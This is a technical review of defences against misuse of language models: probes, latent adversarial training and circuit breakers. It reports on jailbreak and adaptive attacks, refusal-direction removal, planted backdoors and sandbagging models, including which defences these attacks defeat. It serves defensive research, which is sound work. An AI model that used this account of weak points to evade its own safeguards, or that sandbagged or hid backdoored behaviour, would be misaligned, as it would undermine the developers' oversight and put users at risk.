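In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other inputs, including prompts of around 900,000 tokens that combined a harmful request with large amounts of ordinary code. The table shows the share of attacks that three detectors missed.

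| Input | Linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose 1,000 harmful tokens score 5 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1. The average is about −0.99, almost the same as without the attack. The improved probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so harmless tokens elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the attack's score. Keeping the highest score can cause false alarms, because a longer prompt gives harmless text more chances to score high by accident. One probe that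 kept only the highest-scoring tokens flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.2% for the improved probe.

Better training data solved the same problem. Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. It missed 87.9% of the long attacks when trained without long prompts and 1.3% when trained with some, but including them made training cost 22 times as much. The researchers conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable design and varied data. Neither the design nor the data solved the problem of disguised attacks. For the last row of the table, another model rewrote each attack once, without trying to learn the probe's weaknesses, and the improved probe still missed more than two-fifths of them. The researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

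*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that Anthropic uses as the first stage of a larger system. The probe monitors conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a month of real traffic, it passed about 5.5% of conversations to a separate classifier. The system combined the two scores and would have refused 0.05% of requests. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts to break the system, and they found one serious weakness. Nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

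These results are for the whole system, but Cunningham and colleagues also tested a probe alone, on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by people whose attacks were not in the training data. A probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. The probe and a separate classifier also tended to make different mistakes, more so than two separate classifiers did, which makes a second check worthwhile. The forbidden subject was the same as in training, so the test doesn't measure how well the probe detects other kinds of harm.

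### Broad data or a well-chosen concept?

Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute their success largely to the size and variety of their data. Detection of sabotage kept improving as they increased the training set from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000. But even the smallest set included transcripts from all 28 families, so this experiment tested the effect of size but not variety.

Other researchers have gained little from adding training data or making it more varied. Cooney and colleagues retrained Apollo's probe on a more varied set, and its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Cunningham and colleagues found that a quarter of their data was enough. Their result is easier to explain because they tested the probe on the same subject it was trained on, and a probe that already recognises that subject may gain little from more data.

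The best evidence that broader training data helps comes from comparing the FIBS probes with the one that Cooney and colleagues trained on lies about cities. Both methods ask a follow-up question and look for a lie in the answer, and the researchers tested both on models with the same hidden goals. The FIBS probes, which were trained on broader data, were much better at detecting lies. The probe designs also differed, but even the simpler FIBS probes did well on most tests with large models, so design is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

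More training data can't help a probe detect a concept that is absent from the model's processing. The FIBS probe that caught the cloud-provider model lying to business customers missed its denials to free customers, and more examples of lies probably wouldn't have changed that. A lie detector would also have missed the agents' sabotage if nobody had thought to ask about it. The choice of concept and question therefore determines which failures a probe can catch, while the data mostly affects how reliably it catches them.

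A developer could run probes for several concepts at once, but each one adds false alarms, so the thresholds have to be stricter. Zhang and colleagues combined their probe for false reports with probes for concealment and evasive wording. At a 2% false positive rate, the combination caught 14 of 39 deceptive transcripts, fewer than the 21 that the false-report probe caught alone.

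## Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) tries to prevent failures, while probes can only detect them. The designer doesn't have to describe any failure to use the untargeted version of LAT.

### From inputs to activations

LAT adapts the adversarial training that researchers use for image classifiers, in which an optimiser changes each training input slightly to raise the model's error. Ordinary adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

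min over θ of [sum over examples i of (max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)), yᵢ))], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the correct answer, and L is the loss, which measures the model's error. The function f stands for the layers up to some chosen point and g for the remaining layers. The optimiser picks the disturbance δᵢ, whose size can't exceed ε. LAT changes only the place where the disturbance enters:

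min over θ of [sum over examples i of (max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ))], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

One reason to perturb a model's activations instead of its inputs is that some failures are very hard to trigger through inputs. Adam Jermyn's essay *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) describes a hypothetical model that misbehaves only when its input contains the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Nobody can produce that input during training. But the model must register the solution somewhere in its activations, and an optimiser with access to them could directly make the model act as if the solution were present. Developers could then train the model to behave well even in that state.

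For example, suppose a layer has two activations, (1, 1), and the model multiplies them by the output weights (2, −1) and adds the results. The output is 2 − 1 = 1, and any positive output counts as correct. If the optimiser can change each activation by at most 0.5, it lowers the first and raises the second, giving (0.5, 1.5). The output falls to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is wrong.

Training could fix this by changing the output weights to (2, 0), which would raise the worst possible output to 1. Doubling both output weights would not work, because the worst output would be −1. Doubling the activations to (2, 2) would raise the worst output to 0.5, but only by making the disturbance smaller relative to the activations. Setting ε as a share of the activations' size prevents this, and Casper and colleagues did so when they compared layers.

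In a real model, the output depends on the activations in a more complicated way, so the optimiser takes many small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It shrinks the disturbance whenever it exceeds the limit.

### States that no prompt produces

The optimiser can reach states that no real input produces, which may help it cover unknown failures but may also waste training. A recent proof suggests that nearly all disturbed states are of this kind. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, if someone adds the same vector to a model's activations at every token, the probability that any prompt produces exactly the resulting activations is zero. Prompts consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space, and a shifted point almost never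 lands on another. Even if someone chooses the vector to force a match at one token, the match fails at the next.

LAT's disturbances can differ from token to token, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, but the same reasoning seems to apply. LAT may still be useful, because two different internal states can lead to the same behaviour. Experiments are needed to determine whether training on unreachable states protects against reachable failures.

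### The first broad test

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in three kinds of model, then trained each model further on clean data. They compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training and with training that randomly disturbed the activations. None of the further training used the backdoors' triggers or the attacks in the test.

The first model classified photographs and had eight backdoors, four triggered by a small patch in the picture and four by a natural feature already in some pictures. Casper and colleagues trained many versions with different limits on the disturbance, and tested them on the triggers and on 18 attacks from the benchmark of unforeseen image attacks. They plotted each version's accuracy on normal pictures against its accuracy under attack. The versions with the best trade-offs form a curve, and a larger area under it means better trade-offs.

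For both the 18 attacks and the patch backdoors, LAT improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For the natural-feature backdoors, it improved the area by only 1.5% more. Every version on the three curves came from LAT.

The second model judged whether a text described someone being injured. Each of its eight backdoors was a single mislabelled sentence, repeated 250 times in the training data. For text, Casper and colleagues applied ordinary adversarial training to the vectors the model looks up for each token, because nobody can change a word by a small amount. LAT's advantage was 1.1% on attacks written by people and 1.0% on the backdoors. These backdoors were rather artificial, since the trigger was the whole sentence, so removing one meant little more than forgetting a memorised example.

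The third model was Llama 2 7B, which Casper and colleagues trained on a mixture of good and bad answers. They also taught it to follow each of eight keywords with a particular nonsense sentence. They then trained it on good answers only and checked how well it forgot the rest. The results depended on the dataset:

| Dataset | Forgetting bad answers | Forgetting backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | No clear difference | LAT better |
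| BeaverTails | LAT better | Ordinary adversarial training better |

The eight backdoors were the same in both rows, and nobody has explained why the ranking reversed. Casper and colleagues also measured only the probability the model assigned to each text, and didn't try any jailbreaks. The experiments are therefore good evidence that LAT can help image classifiers against attacks outside the design set, but much weaker evidence that it can help language models.

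### Training that makes a model worse

On images, ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the classifier more vulnerable to the 18 unforeseen attacks, though some improved. Kang and colleagues had found that similar training usually helped against such attacks, so LAT's 68% lead may partly reflect how badly ordinary adversarial training did in this experiment.

In the language model, all three methods sometimes strengthened the backdoors. This happened even with random disturbances, so the search for the worst disturbance can't be the only cause. Whether it happened depended on the settings and on when training stopped. Casper and colleagues could see the problem because they knew the triggers. A developer who doesn't know about the backdoor can't tell which settings would strengthen it.

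### Naming the behaviour

In targeted LAT, the optimiser pushes the model towards a particular bad answer. If ỹᵢ is the bad answer to prompt xᵢ, the optimiser's task changes from

max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) to min over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ).

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used the method to defend against jailbreaks. For each harmful request, they supplied a harmful answer and a refusal. The optimiser disturbed the model's activations on the request to make the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. With the disturbance in place, they trained the model to favour the refusal over the harmful answer. Separate training on harmless conversations, without disturbances, helped the model stay useful.

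With targeted LAT, the designer no longer has to know any jailbreaks but must specify the harm, so the method is about as threat-agnostic as a probe for harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B. PAIR uses a language model to revise its prompts, AutoPrompt searches for strings of tokens, a prefilling attack supplies the beginning of the model's answer, and a many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

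| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for much of the improvement on most attacks. The last column also includes adversarial training on the token vectors, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the model by hand, for example by asking about the history of Molotov cocktails and then how to make one.

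They also tried an untargeted version, in which the optimiser only pushed the model away from refusing. It did about as well or slightly worse on most attacks, but much worse on GCG and prefilling. This is probably because a model can fail to refuse in many ways, including by writing nonsense, so the optimiser was less likely to find the states that produce a helpful answer to a harmful request. The designers still had to name the harm, because they trained this version on harmful requests paired with refusals.

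Targeted LAT did better on backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five models that gave harmful answers after a secret keyword, using unrelated examples of harmful and harmless answers. A separate model scored the answers for safety. When the prompt included the keyword, one of the models scored −12.9 before training. Training it to prefer harmless answers raised this to −8.7, and adding LAT raised it to 2.7. On another model, the score with the keyword rose only to about 0, compared with 3.9 without it, so some of the backdoor's effect probably remained.

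A third experiment used targeted LAT to remove knowledge that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Repeatedly retraining the models on just two examples restored 60% of the lost performance, compared with 75% when the knowledge had been removed without LAT. Much of the knowledge therefore seems to have been hidden rather than erased.

### What LAT does to refusal

Earlier research had found that a single direction in the activations largely controls whether a chat model refuses. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) expected untargeted LAT to spread refusal over more directions, which would make refusal harder to switch off. They compared Llama 2 7B with two versions of it that had been trained further, one with LAT and one with adversarial training on the token vectors.

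The researchers gave each model 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and subtracted the activations for one request in each pair from those for the other. LAT had concentrated the representation, with the two main directions accounting for about 74% of the variation in these differences, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% in the other version.

Abbas and colleagues then removed each model's refusal direction from its activations:

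x′ = x − (r·x)r,

where x is an activation vector and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The LAT model went on to refuse 16.9% of harmful requests, the original model 20.4%, and the version with adversarial training on the token vectors 38.1%. With 520 requests, the difference between the first two could easily be chance, but the third did clearly better. The direction taken from the LAT model was also the most effective one for switching off refusals in all three models.

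Only someone who can edit activations could carry out this attack, and Casper and colleagues say they did not design LAT to stop such people. The result is still a reason for caution with open models, whose weights anyone can download. However, it comes from one model, and a targeted version of LAT might behave differently.

### Broader training without a list of harms

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out that adversarially trained models still fail when someone rewrites a harmful request in the past tense or translates it. They blame training data that covers too few of the ways people might phrase a request, and use another language model to generate more varied examples.

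Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that the disturbances are too uniform. If the optimiser always pushes towards a fixed harmful answer, the model is trained to resist only one kind of misbehaviour. They instead search for 64 disturbances at once, aiming for each to cause a large and different change in a later layer. The optimiser does this by maximising the nuclear norm of the matrix of changes, which is the sum of its singular values. For two changes of length 1, the norm is about 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles.

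The disturbances led models to comply in different ways, such as writing code, playing a role or switching languages. The designer still supplies refusals and harmful requests, but no harmful answers or jailbreaks. The table gives harmfulness scores for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers, where lower is better.

| Attack | Original model | Targeted LAT | Target-free LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 49.9 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
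| TAP | 34.3 | 17.7 | 11.6 |
| Translated requests | 15.8 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| CodeChameleon, which hides requests in code | 23.3 | 19.9 | 6.3 |

Targeted LAT barely helped against CodeChameleon, including on Llama 3 and Mistral. On Qwen, training with the 64 most different disturbances worked as well as training with all 512, which supports the explanation that variety matters. However, Qwen's rate of refusing harmless but suspicious-sounding requests rose from 5.6% to 12.5%. That figure may understate the problem, because Chen and colleagues trained on other prompts from the benchmark they used to measure it.

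Another approach trains models without any harmful requests. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 66 statements from the kind of questionnaire psychologists use to measure personality. The optimiser disturbs the activations to make the model accept an undesirable description of itself or reject a desirable one, and the model learns to answer correctly anyway. On benchmarks of harmful requests, Llama 3 gave the wrong response 2.6% of the time on average, down from 6.9%.

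Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) followed up with *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, which used only undesirable statements, such as "I insult people", with disagreement as the correct answer. The attack success rate on Qwen3 8B fell to almost zero for most of the six attacks. If this result holds up, it is a striking case of generalisation, because the training data describes neither the attacks nor the harms.

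The models may not have learned to recognise harm. Le and colleagues' version of Llama 3 refused 97.3% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, only slightly better than the 99.6% for targeted LAT. In the follow-up, Qwen3 refused 66% of such requests, compared with 53% before training and 99% after targeted LAT. This refusal rate is much lower than Llama 3's, but the models and statements differed.

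Merzouk and colleagues found that training on reversed, shuffled or irrelevant statements could also eventually make attacks fail, although it severely damaged the model's general abilities. Some of the protection may therefore come from disrupting the model rather than improving its character. The content of the statements probably matters as well. In the earlier study, TAP succeeded in 38% of attempts on a model trained with reversed answers, compared with 26% on the untrained model and 6% on the properly trained one.

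The results on Mistral 7B are puzzling. After a short period of training, plain harmful requests succeeded 33% of the time, but requests with a string found by GCG search succeeded only 3% of the time. An attacker can leave out the string, so the true success rate is at least 33%. Merzouk and colleagues ran the search directly against the trained model, but it is a poor test of robustness because its strings made requests less likely to succeed. They also did not design an attack around the personality training itself.

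The effect of targeted LAT on a model's usefulness also varies between studies. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama 2 model answered 96% of harmless requests. Le and colleagues found that targeted LAT reduced Llama 2's score on a test with harmless prompts from 0.78 to 0.13. The tests were different, but a developer can't assume that LAT leaves a model useful.

### What the layer and the limit assume

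Choosing which layer to perturb implies a guess about where in the model the unknown failure arises. If the perturbation is near the output, the optimiser can force a bad word directly, with few layers left to correct it. An early perturbation has to cause the failure through all the later layers, so the optimiser may not find one that triggers a failure involving complicated judgement.

Researchers have chosen quite different layers to perturb. Casper and colleagues got the best results near the end of their image classifier, but at layer 3 of 24 in their text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2. Merzouk and colleagues found that layers 8 to 16 worked best on their own, while Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers spread through the model. All three groups used known failures to help choose their layers, and an unknown failure might require a different layer.

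Because the disturbance is limited to ε, training can only reach failures that lie close to the model's normal states. Suppose the model in the earlier example has a third activation that is normally 0, and a backdoor's trigger raises it to 3. The output falls by 10 for every unit this activation rises above 2, so the trigger changes the output from 1 to −9. A disturbance of 0.5 can't raise the third activation to 2, so training never encounters the backdoor. With a limit of 2.5, the optimiser could reach it, but it could also lower the output to −6.5 by changing only the first two activations, and training would mostly deal with that.

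A commenter on Jermyn's essay raised this problem and proposed limiting the total size of the disturbance, so that the optimiser can apply all of it to one activation. Sheshadri and colleagues use this kind of limit. But the optimiser still has to find the right activation, and in the example a small change to the third one doesn't affect the output in a way that would guide the search.

The same limit can also affect models differently. Chen and colleagues used a strength of 1.5 for Llama 3 and Mistral but 15 for Qwen 2.5. They tested the trained models on jailbreaks and found that, on Qwen, weaker disturbances gave less protection, while stronger ones gave slightly less protection and more needless refusals. Merzouk and colleagues, by contrast, used the same limit for all three of their models and found little benefit from raising it beyond a fairly low value.

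Training can also make a model resist the disturbances without removing the failure. If the backdoor in the example switched on at 0.4 instead of 2, the optimiser could reach it, but training might only move the threshold to 0.6. Disturbances of 0.5 would then no longer activate the backdoor, but the trigger still would. Jermyn expected a deceptive model to become too hard for the optimiser to read once its deception was well established, so he wanted LAT to begin before deception could develop. The experiments so far have all applied LAT to models that were already trained.

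## Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers use disturbance in the opposite way to latent adversarial training (LAT). The designer trains the model to disrupt its own activations once it starts to write something harmful, so that the answer breaks down before it helps anyone. Zou and colleagues introduced the idea and its main version, representation rerouting, in June 2024.

### Two sets of text

The first set, the circuit breaker set, puts the model into the states that the designer wants to disrupt. Zou and colleagues used a language model without safety training to write short harmful requests in many categories, along with harmful answers. They removed examples that closely resembled anything in HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests they used for testing. The second set, the retain set, contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful.

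If a model already refuses harmful requests, as Llama 3 does, a harmful request can put it into a refusing state, but circuit breakers are meant to disrupt the state that follows once an attack gets past the refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore added examples that contain only the harmful answer, without the request. This reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing. Leaving out these refusals lowered the attacks' success rate further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable.

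### The two losses

The original model stays fixed during training and serves as a reference. A copy of it gets adapters, which are small matrices added to the existing weights, and training changes only these. Each step goes as follows:

1. Run both models on examples from the circuit breaker set, and record the original activations h and the new activations h′ at layers 10 and 20.
2. Compute the rerouting loss, max(0, h·h′ / (|h| |h′|)), which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with negative values replaced by zero.
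3. Run both models on examples from the retain set and compute the retain loss, |h − h′|.
4. Adjust the adapters to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

Suppose the original activations on a harmful answer are (3, 4), a vector of length 5. If the new activations are (4, 3), the rerouting loss is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, because the direction has barely changed. If they are (4, −3), the loss is (12 − 12)/25 = 0, because the two vectors are at right angles. Turning the vector further does not lower the loss. For example, (−3, −4) has a cosine of −1, which the loss counts as 0.

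The rerouting loss doesn't specify where the activations should go instead, which helps explain why these models often produce gibberish rather than a polite refusal when the circuit breaker takes effect. Zou and colleagues also tried pushing the activations towards a fixed random direction, but that training failed to converge on Llama 3.

The weights of the two losses change during training. At step t of T, they are

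rerouting weight = α(1 − t/2T) and retain weight = αt/2T.

For Llama 3, α was 10 and T was 150. The weight on breaking the harmful states therefore fell from almost 10 at the start to 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the weight on keeping the ordinary states intact rose from almost 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Training took 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and the finished model needs no separate filter.

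### Results on ten tests

Zou and colleagues tested the models on plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The table shows the attack success rates for seven of these ten tests and the average for all ten. In the attack on input vectors, the attacker optimises the vectors that enter the first layer, which nobody can do through a chat window.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral 7B with rerouting | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with rerouting |
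|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Translated requests | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Input vectors | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
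| Average of all ten | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

R2D2, the Mistral model trained specifically against GCG, did slightly better than rerouting on GCG and on translated requests, but rerouting did far better on the other attacks in the table.

The models lost little ability. Llama's average on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 68.8 to 68.3, and Mistral's stayed at 65.4. Of 500 harmless requests from real users, Llama refused or answered with gibberish 6.2%, up from 2.2%, and Mistral 3.4%, up from 2.0%. Zou and colleagues considered only single exchanges, so their results don't cover attacks spread over a conversation.

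### Images, agents and other kinds of harm

Attackers can also hide an instruction in an image by adjusting its pixels until the model complies with a harmful request. On 133 harmful requests with images, this attack succeeded 91.0% of the time on an ordinary Mistral-based model and 14.3% of the time after rerouting. With a written instruction to refuse harmful requests, the requests succeeded 12.0% of the time without the attack and 96.2% of the time with it.

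To test agents, Zou and colleagues wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, such as emailing someone about a fake lottery prize. Llama 3 attempted 58% of them before rerouting and 8% afterwards. When forced to begin its answer with the name of the tool, it attempted 82% before and 14% after. Its score on ordinary tool use rose from 74.8 to 76.0.

In both experiments, the researchers had added harmful examples to the training data, using images in one and tool calls in the other. The results show that the method works in these settings, but not that rerouting trained on plain text would extend to them. Zou and colleagues suggest that changing the circuit breaker set might also reduce dishonesty or power-seeking, but they did not test this, and someone would have to supply examples of the behaviour.

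The test across categories of harm mentioned earlier divided the data into six categories, with a separate model trained on each. On Llama, training on broad categories carried over to the others better than training on narrow ones. For example, training on "harmful and illegal activities" protected against more of the other categories than training on cybercrime did. On Mistral, the choice of category mattered less.

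### Probes trained on the same data

Zou and colleagues also trained harmfulness probes on the same two sets. A probe checks every token of the answer, and if it flags one, a refusal replaces the whole answer. They set the threshold so that the system with the probe refused about as many harmless requests as the rerouted model did.

| Average attack success rate on five tests | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
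|---|---|---|
| No extra defence | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Small neural network as probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having examples of harmful answers and monitoring the model throughout its answer, rather than from rerouting itself. On Mistral, the small network defended against handwritten jailbreaks and the attack on input vectors better than rerouting did. But the comparison favours the probes, because the attacks were not optimised to evade them. A developer can also combine the two methods. Rerouting often makes the activations much larger when it takes effect, so a probe could detect the increase and stop the answer with a clear message.

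### Is there one harmful state?

Zou and colleagues call the method attack-agnostic because, they argue, every attack leads to the same harmful states. The states can't be exactly the same, so the claim has to be that they are similar enough for training on some of them to disrupt the rest. Attention carries information over from earlier tokens, so the activations on the same harmful sentence differ slightly depending on the prompt before it. Different attacks also lead to different sentences, for instance in another language or as part of a story.

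The results on unfamiliar attacks support this weaker claim, and so do the probes, since even a linear formula fitted without any attacks detected most of the harmful answers. But on rerouted Mistral, attack success ranged from zero for AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks automatically, to 23.3% for PAIR. Wording also affected when the circuit breaker took effect. When Zou and colleagues gave Mistral the opening of an answer about making an illegal drug, its activations changed while it was still processing that opening. When they put hyphens between the letters of the drug's name, the activations changed only after the model had begun to write.

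Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, measured how well rerouting carries over to altered text. They took 159 harmful requests with their answers, translated them into five languages and randomly changed the capitalisation. For each altered version they computed

ratio = (how far the defence moves the activations on the altered text) / (how far it moves them on the original).

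The researchers took the lowest ratio for each request and averaged the results. A score of 1 would mean that the defence affects even the least affected version of a request as strongly as the original, while a score near 0 would mean that it barely affects at least one version. Circuit breakers scored 0.63 when the researchers measured movement by distance and 0.49 when they measured it by angle. A partial effect may still be enough to spoil an answer, since translated requests succeeded only 3.5% of the time on rerouted Llama. But these scores suggest that the training only weakly affects some harmful states, and an attacker can look for them.

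In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that an adaptive attacker had a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so the result probably doesn't come from an automatic judge mistaking gibberish for harmful answers. They group circuit breakers with defences trained on existing attacks, and argue that such training fails because it doesn't carry over to new attacks. But Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on harmful answers, not on attacks, so that explanation fits them poorly.

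More likely, the model could still reach harmful answers through states that rerouting had not disrupted. It may represent harmful content in several ways, only some of which appeared in training, or it may have one main representation that the adapters disrupt only in familiar contexts. Nasr and colleagues do not report the activations during their attacks, so their result doesn't show which is right. In either case, covering a well-defined set of harmful outputs did not block every way of reaching them.

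### What protection against ordinary attacks is worth

If 1,000 attackers each made one attempt using known jailbreaks or standard tools, spread evenly over the ten tests in the original paper, about 381 would succeed against the ordinary Llama model and 38 against the rerouted one. This reduction is useful when each success does limited damage, but much less reassuring if a single success could be catastrophic or if one skilled attacker can publish a prompt that others can copy. A company that hosts its own model can respond when such a prompt appears, but it can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

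More recent tests confirm that rerouting stops many reused attacks, but they also show that it can disrupt answers to harmless requests, a problem the original tests mostly missed. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 prompts that GCG had produced on 20 different models. They trained Llama 3 and Mistral with their own versions of circuit breakers. Attacks developed on other models then succeeded 0% of the time on Llama 3 and 1.0% on Mistral, but Llama 3 answered 77.1% of a set of harmless requests with gibberish, and Mistral 22.1%.

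These requests came from OR-Bench, which collects harmless prompts that sound harmful, so the figures don't apply to everyday use. Llama's score for ordinary conversation hardly changed, and the adapters that Zou and colleagues published may behave better than the retrained ones. But a developer who counted only refusals would have missed the problem and concluded that the model had become more helpful, because Llama's refusal rate on the same requests fell by 48.6 percentage points.

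### Blocked or removed?

If rerouting removed the ability to produce harmful content, an attacker would have nothing to recover. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) tested whether rerouting removes an ability, using models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password, then applied rerouting to its activations on prompts without the password.

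Their method for recovering a hidden ability changes the activations in one direction at a few layers. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, that separates honest from sandbagged answers, the method replaces h with

h − (h·v)v + t*v,

where t* is the value that h·v has when the model answers honestly. On a model with only the password lock, this recovered 99% of the lost accuracy. After rerouting, it recovered −11%, so the model did slightly worse than before, and further training recovered at most 19%. Le and colleagues think the edits fail because the adapters act again in later layers each time the model runs, and undo any fixed change.

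The ability was still there, however. With the password, the model's accuracy stayed within 0.04 of its original level, and removing the adapters restored the earlier behaviour. Le and colleagues conclude that rerouting leaves the ability "gated, not destroyed". The researchers meant the password to keep working, and adapters leave the original weights unchanged, so neither result is surprising on its own. Together, they show that a model can retain an ability in full even when it is very hard to reach by other means. A successful jailbreak may restore access in much the same way as the password, without anyone having intended it.

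Le and colleagues also found that the choice of test can make recovery look easier than it is. On a rerouted model that other researchers had released, their method seemed to recover 89% of the lost accuracy when they scored only the answer letter the model chose. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and they estimated the real recovery at 35%.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence in models with no password. In *Deep Ignorance*, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and used circuit breakers to suppress knowledge of biology that could be relevant to weapons. When they trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to the subject, the suppressed knowledge soon returned. The same training didn't teach it to models that had never seen the relevant biology texts, so the circuit breakers had only blocked the knowledge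 and hadn't removed it.

This matters most for models that anyone can download, since a user who trains such a model for a harmless purpose could disable the protection by accident. Removing dangerous texts before the model's original training gave far more durable protection, but those models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it. Models with circuit breakers were much worse at answering questions about dangerous topics, even when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two methods, but no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

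### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later methods mostly try to specify where harmful activations should go, which rerouting leaves open. RepBend, which Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) presented in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, minimises

½|change on safe text| − α|change on unsafe text| − β(similarity among the activations on unsafe prompts) + γ(change in the output probabilities on safe text).

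The third term pulls the activations on different unsafe prompts together to make refusals consistent. Yousefpour and colleagues report reductions in attack success of up to 95%. But the second term has no limit, so the loss keeps falling as the activations move further away. Simko and colleagues note that this makes training hard to control. They found that the published RepBend version of Llama 3 solved 49% of a set of school maths problems, down from 75% for the original model, whereas circuit breakers left the score unchanged.

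Simko and colleagues avoid the runaway term by using relative distances. For a harmful example, their loss is

max(0, d(new, centre) − d(new, old) + m),

where "new" and "old" are the activations after and before training, "centre" is the average of the new harmful activations, d is a distance and m is a margin. Suppose the new activations are 2 from the centre and 5 from the old ones, and m is 4. The loss is 2 − 5 + 4 = 1. Once the distance from the old activations reaches 6, the loss is zero and the push stops. A similar term keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from the harmful centre. In a second version, the researchers also train a small attack module inside the model, much as LAT uses an optimiser, to find harmful states that plain requests don't reach.

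The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3. REINFORCE-GCG is a newer variant of GCG. For the attack on input vectors, the researchers tried six settings for each request and kept the most harmful answer.

| Attack and judge | Original | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Relative distances | With attack module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, HarmBench judge | 31.3% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench judge | 52.5% | 13.8% | 11.3% | 0% | 3.8% |
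| Input vectors, HarmBench judge | 100% | 90.2% | 73.2% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Input vectors, StrongREJECT judge | 90.2% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 12.2% | 4.9% |

The last two rows show results for the same attack, scored by different judges. According to Simko and colleagues, the HarmBench judge's verdict often depends on an answer's opening words, even when the rest is nonsense, which probably explains most of the difference. Under either judge, circuit breakers did much worse than the 9.6% in the original paper, at least partly because this attacker had six attempts.

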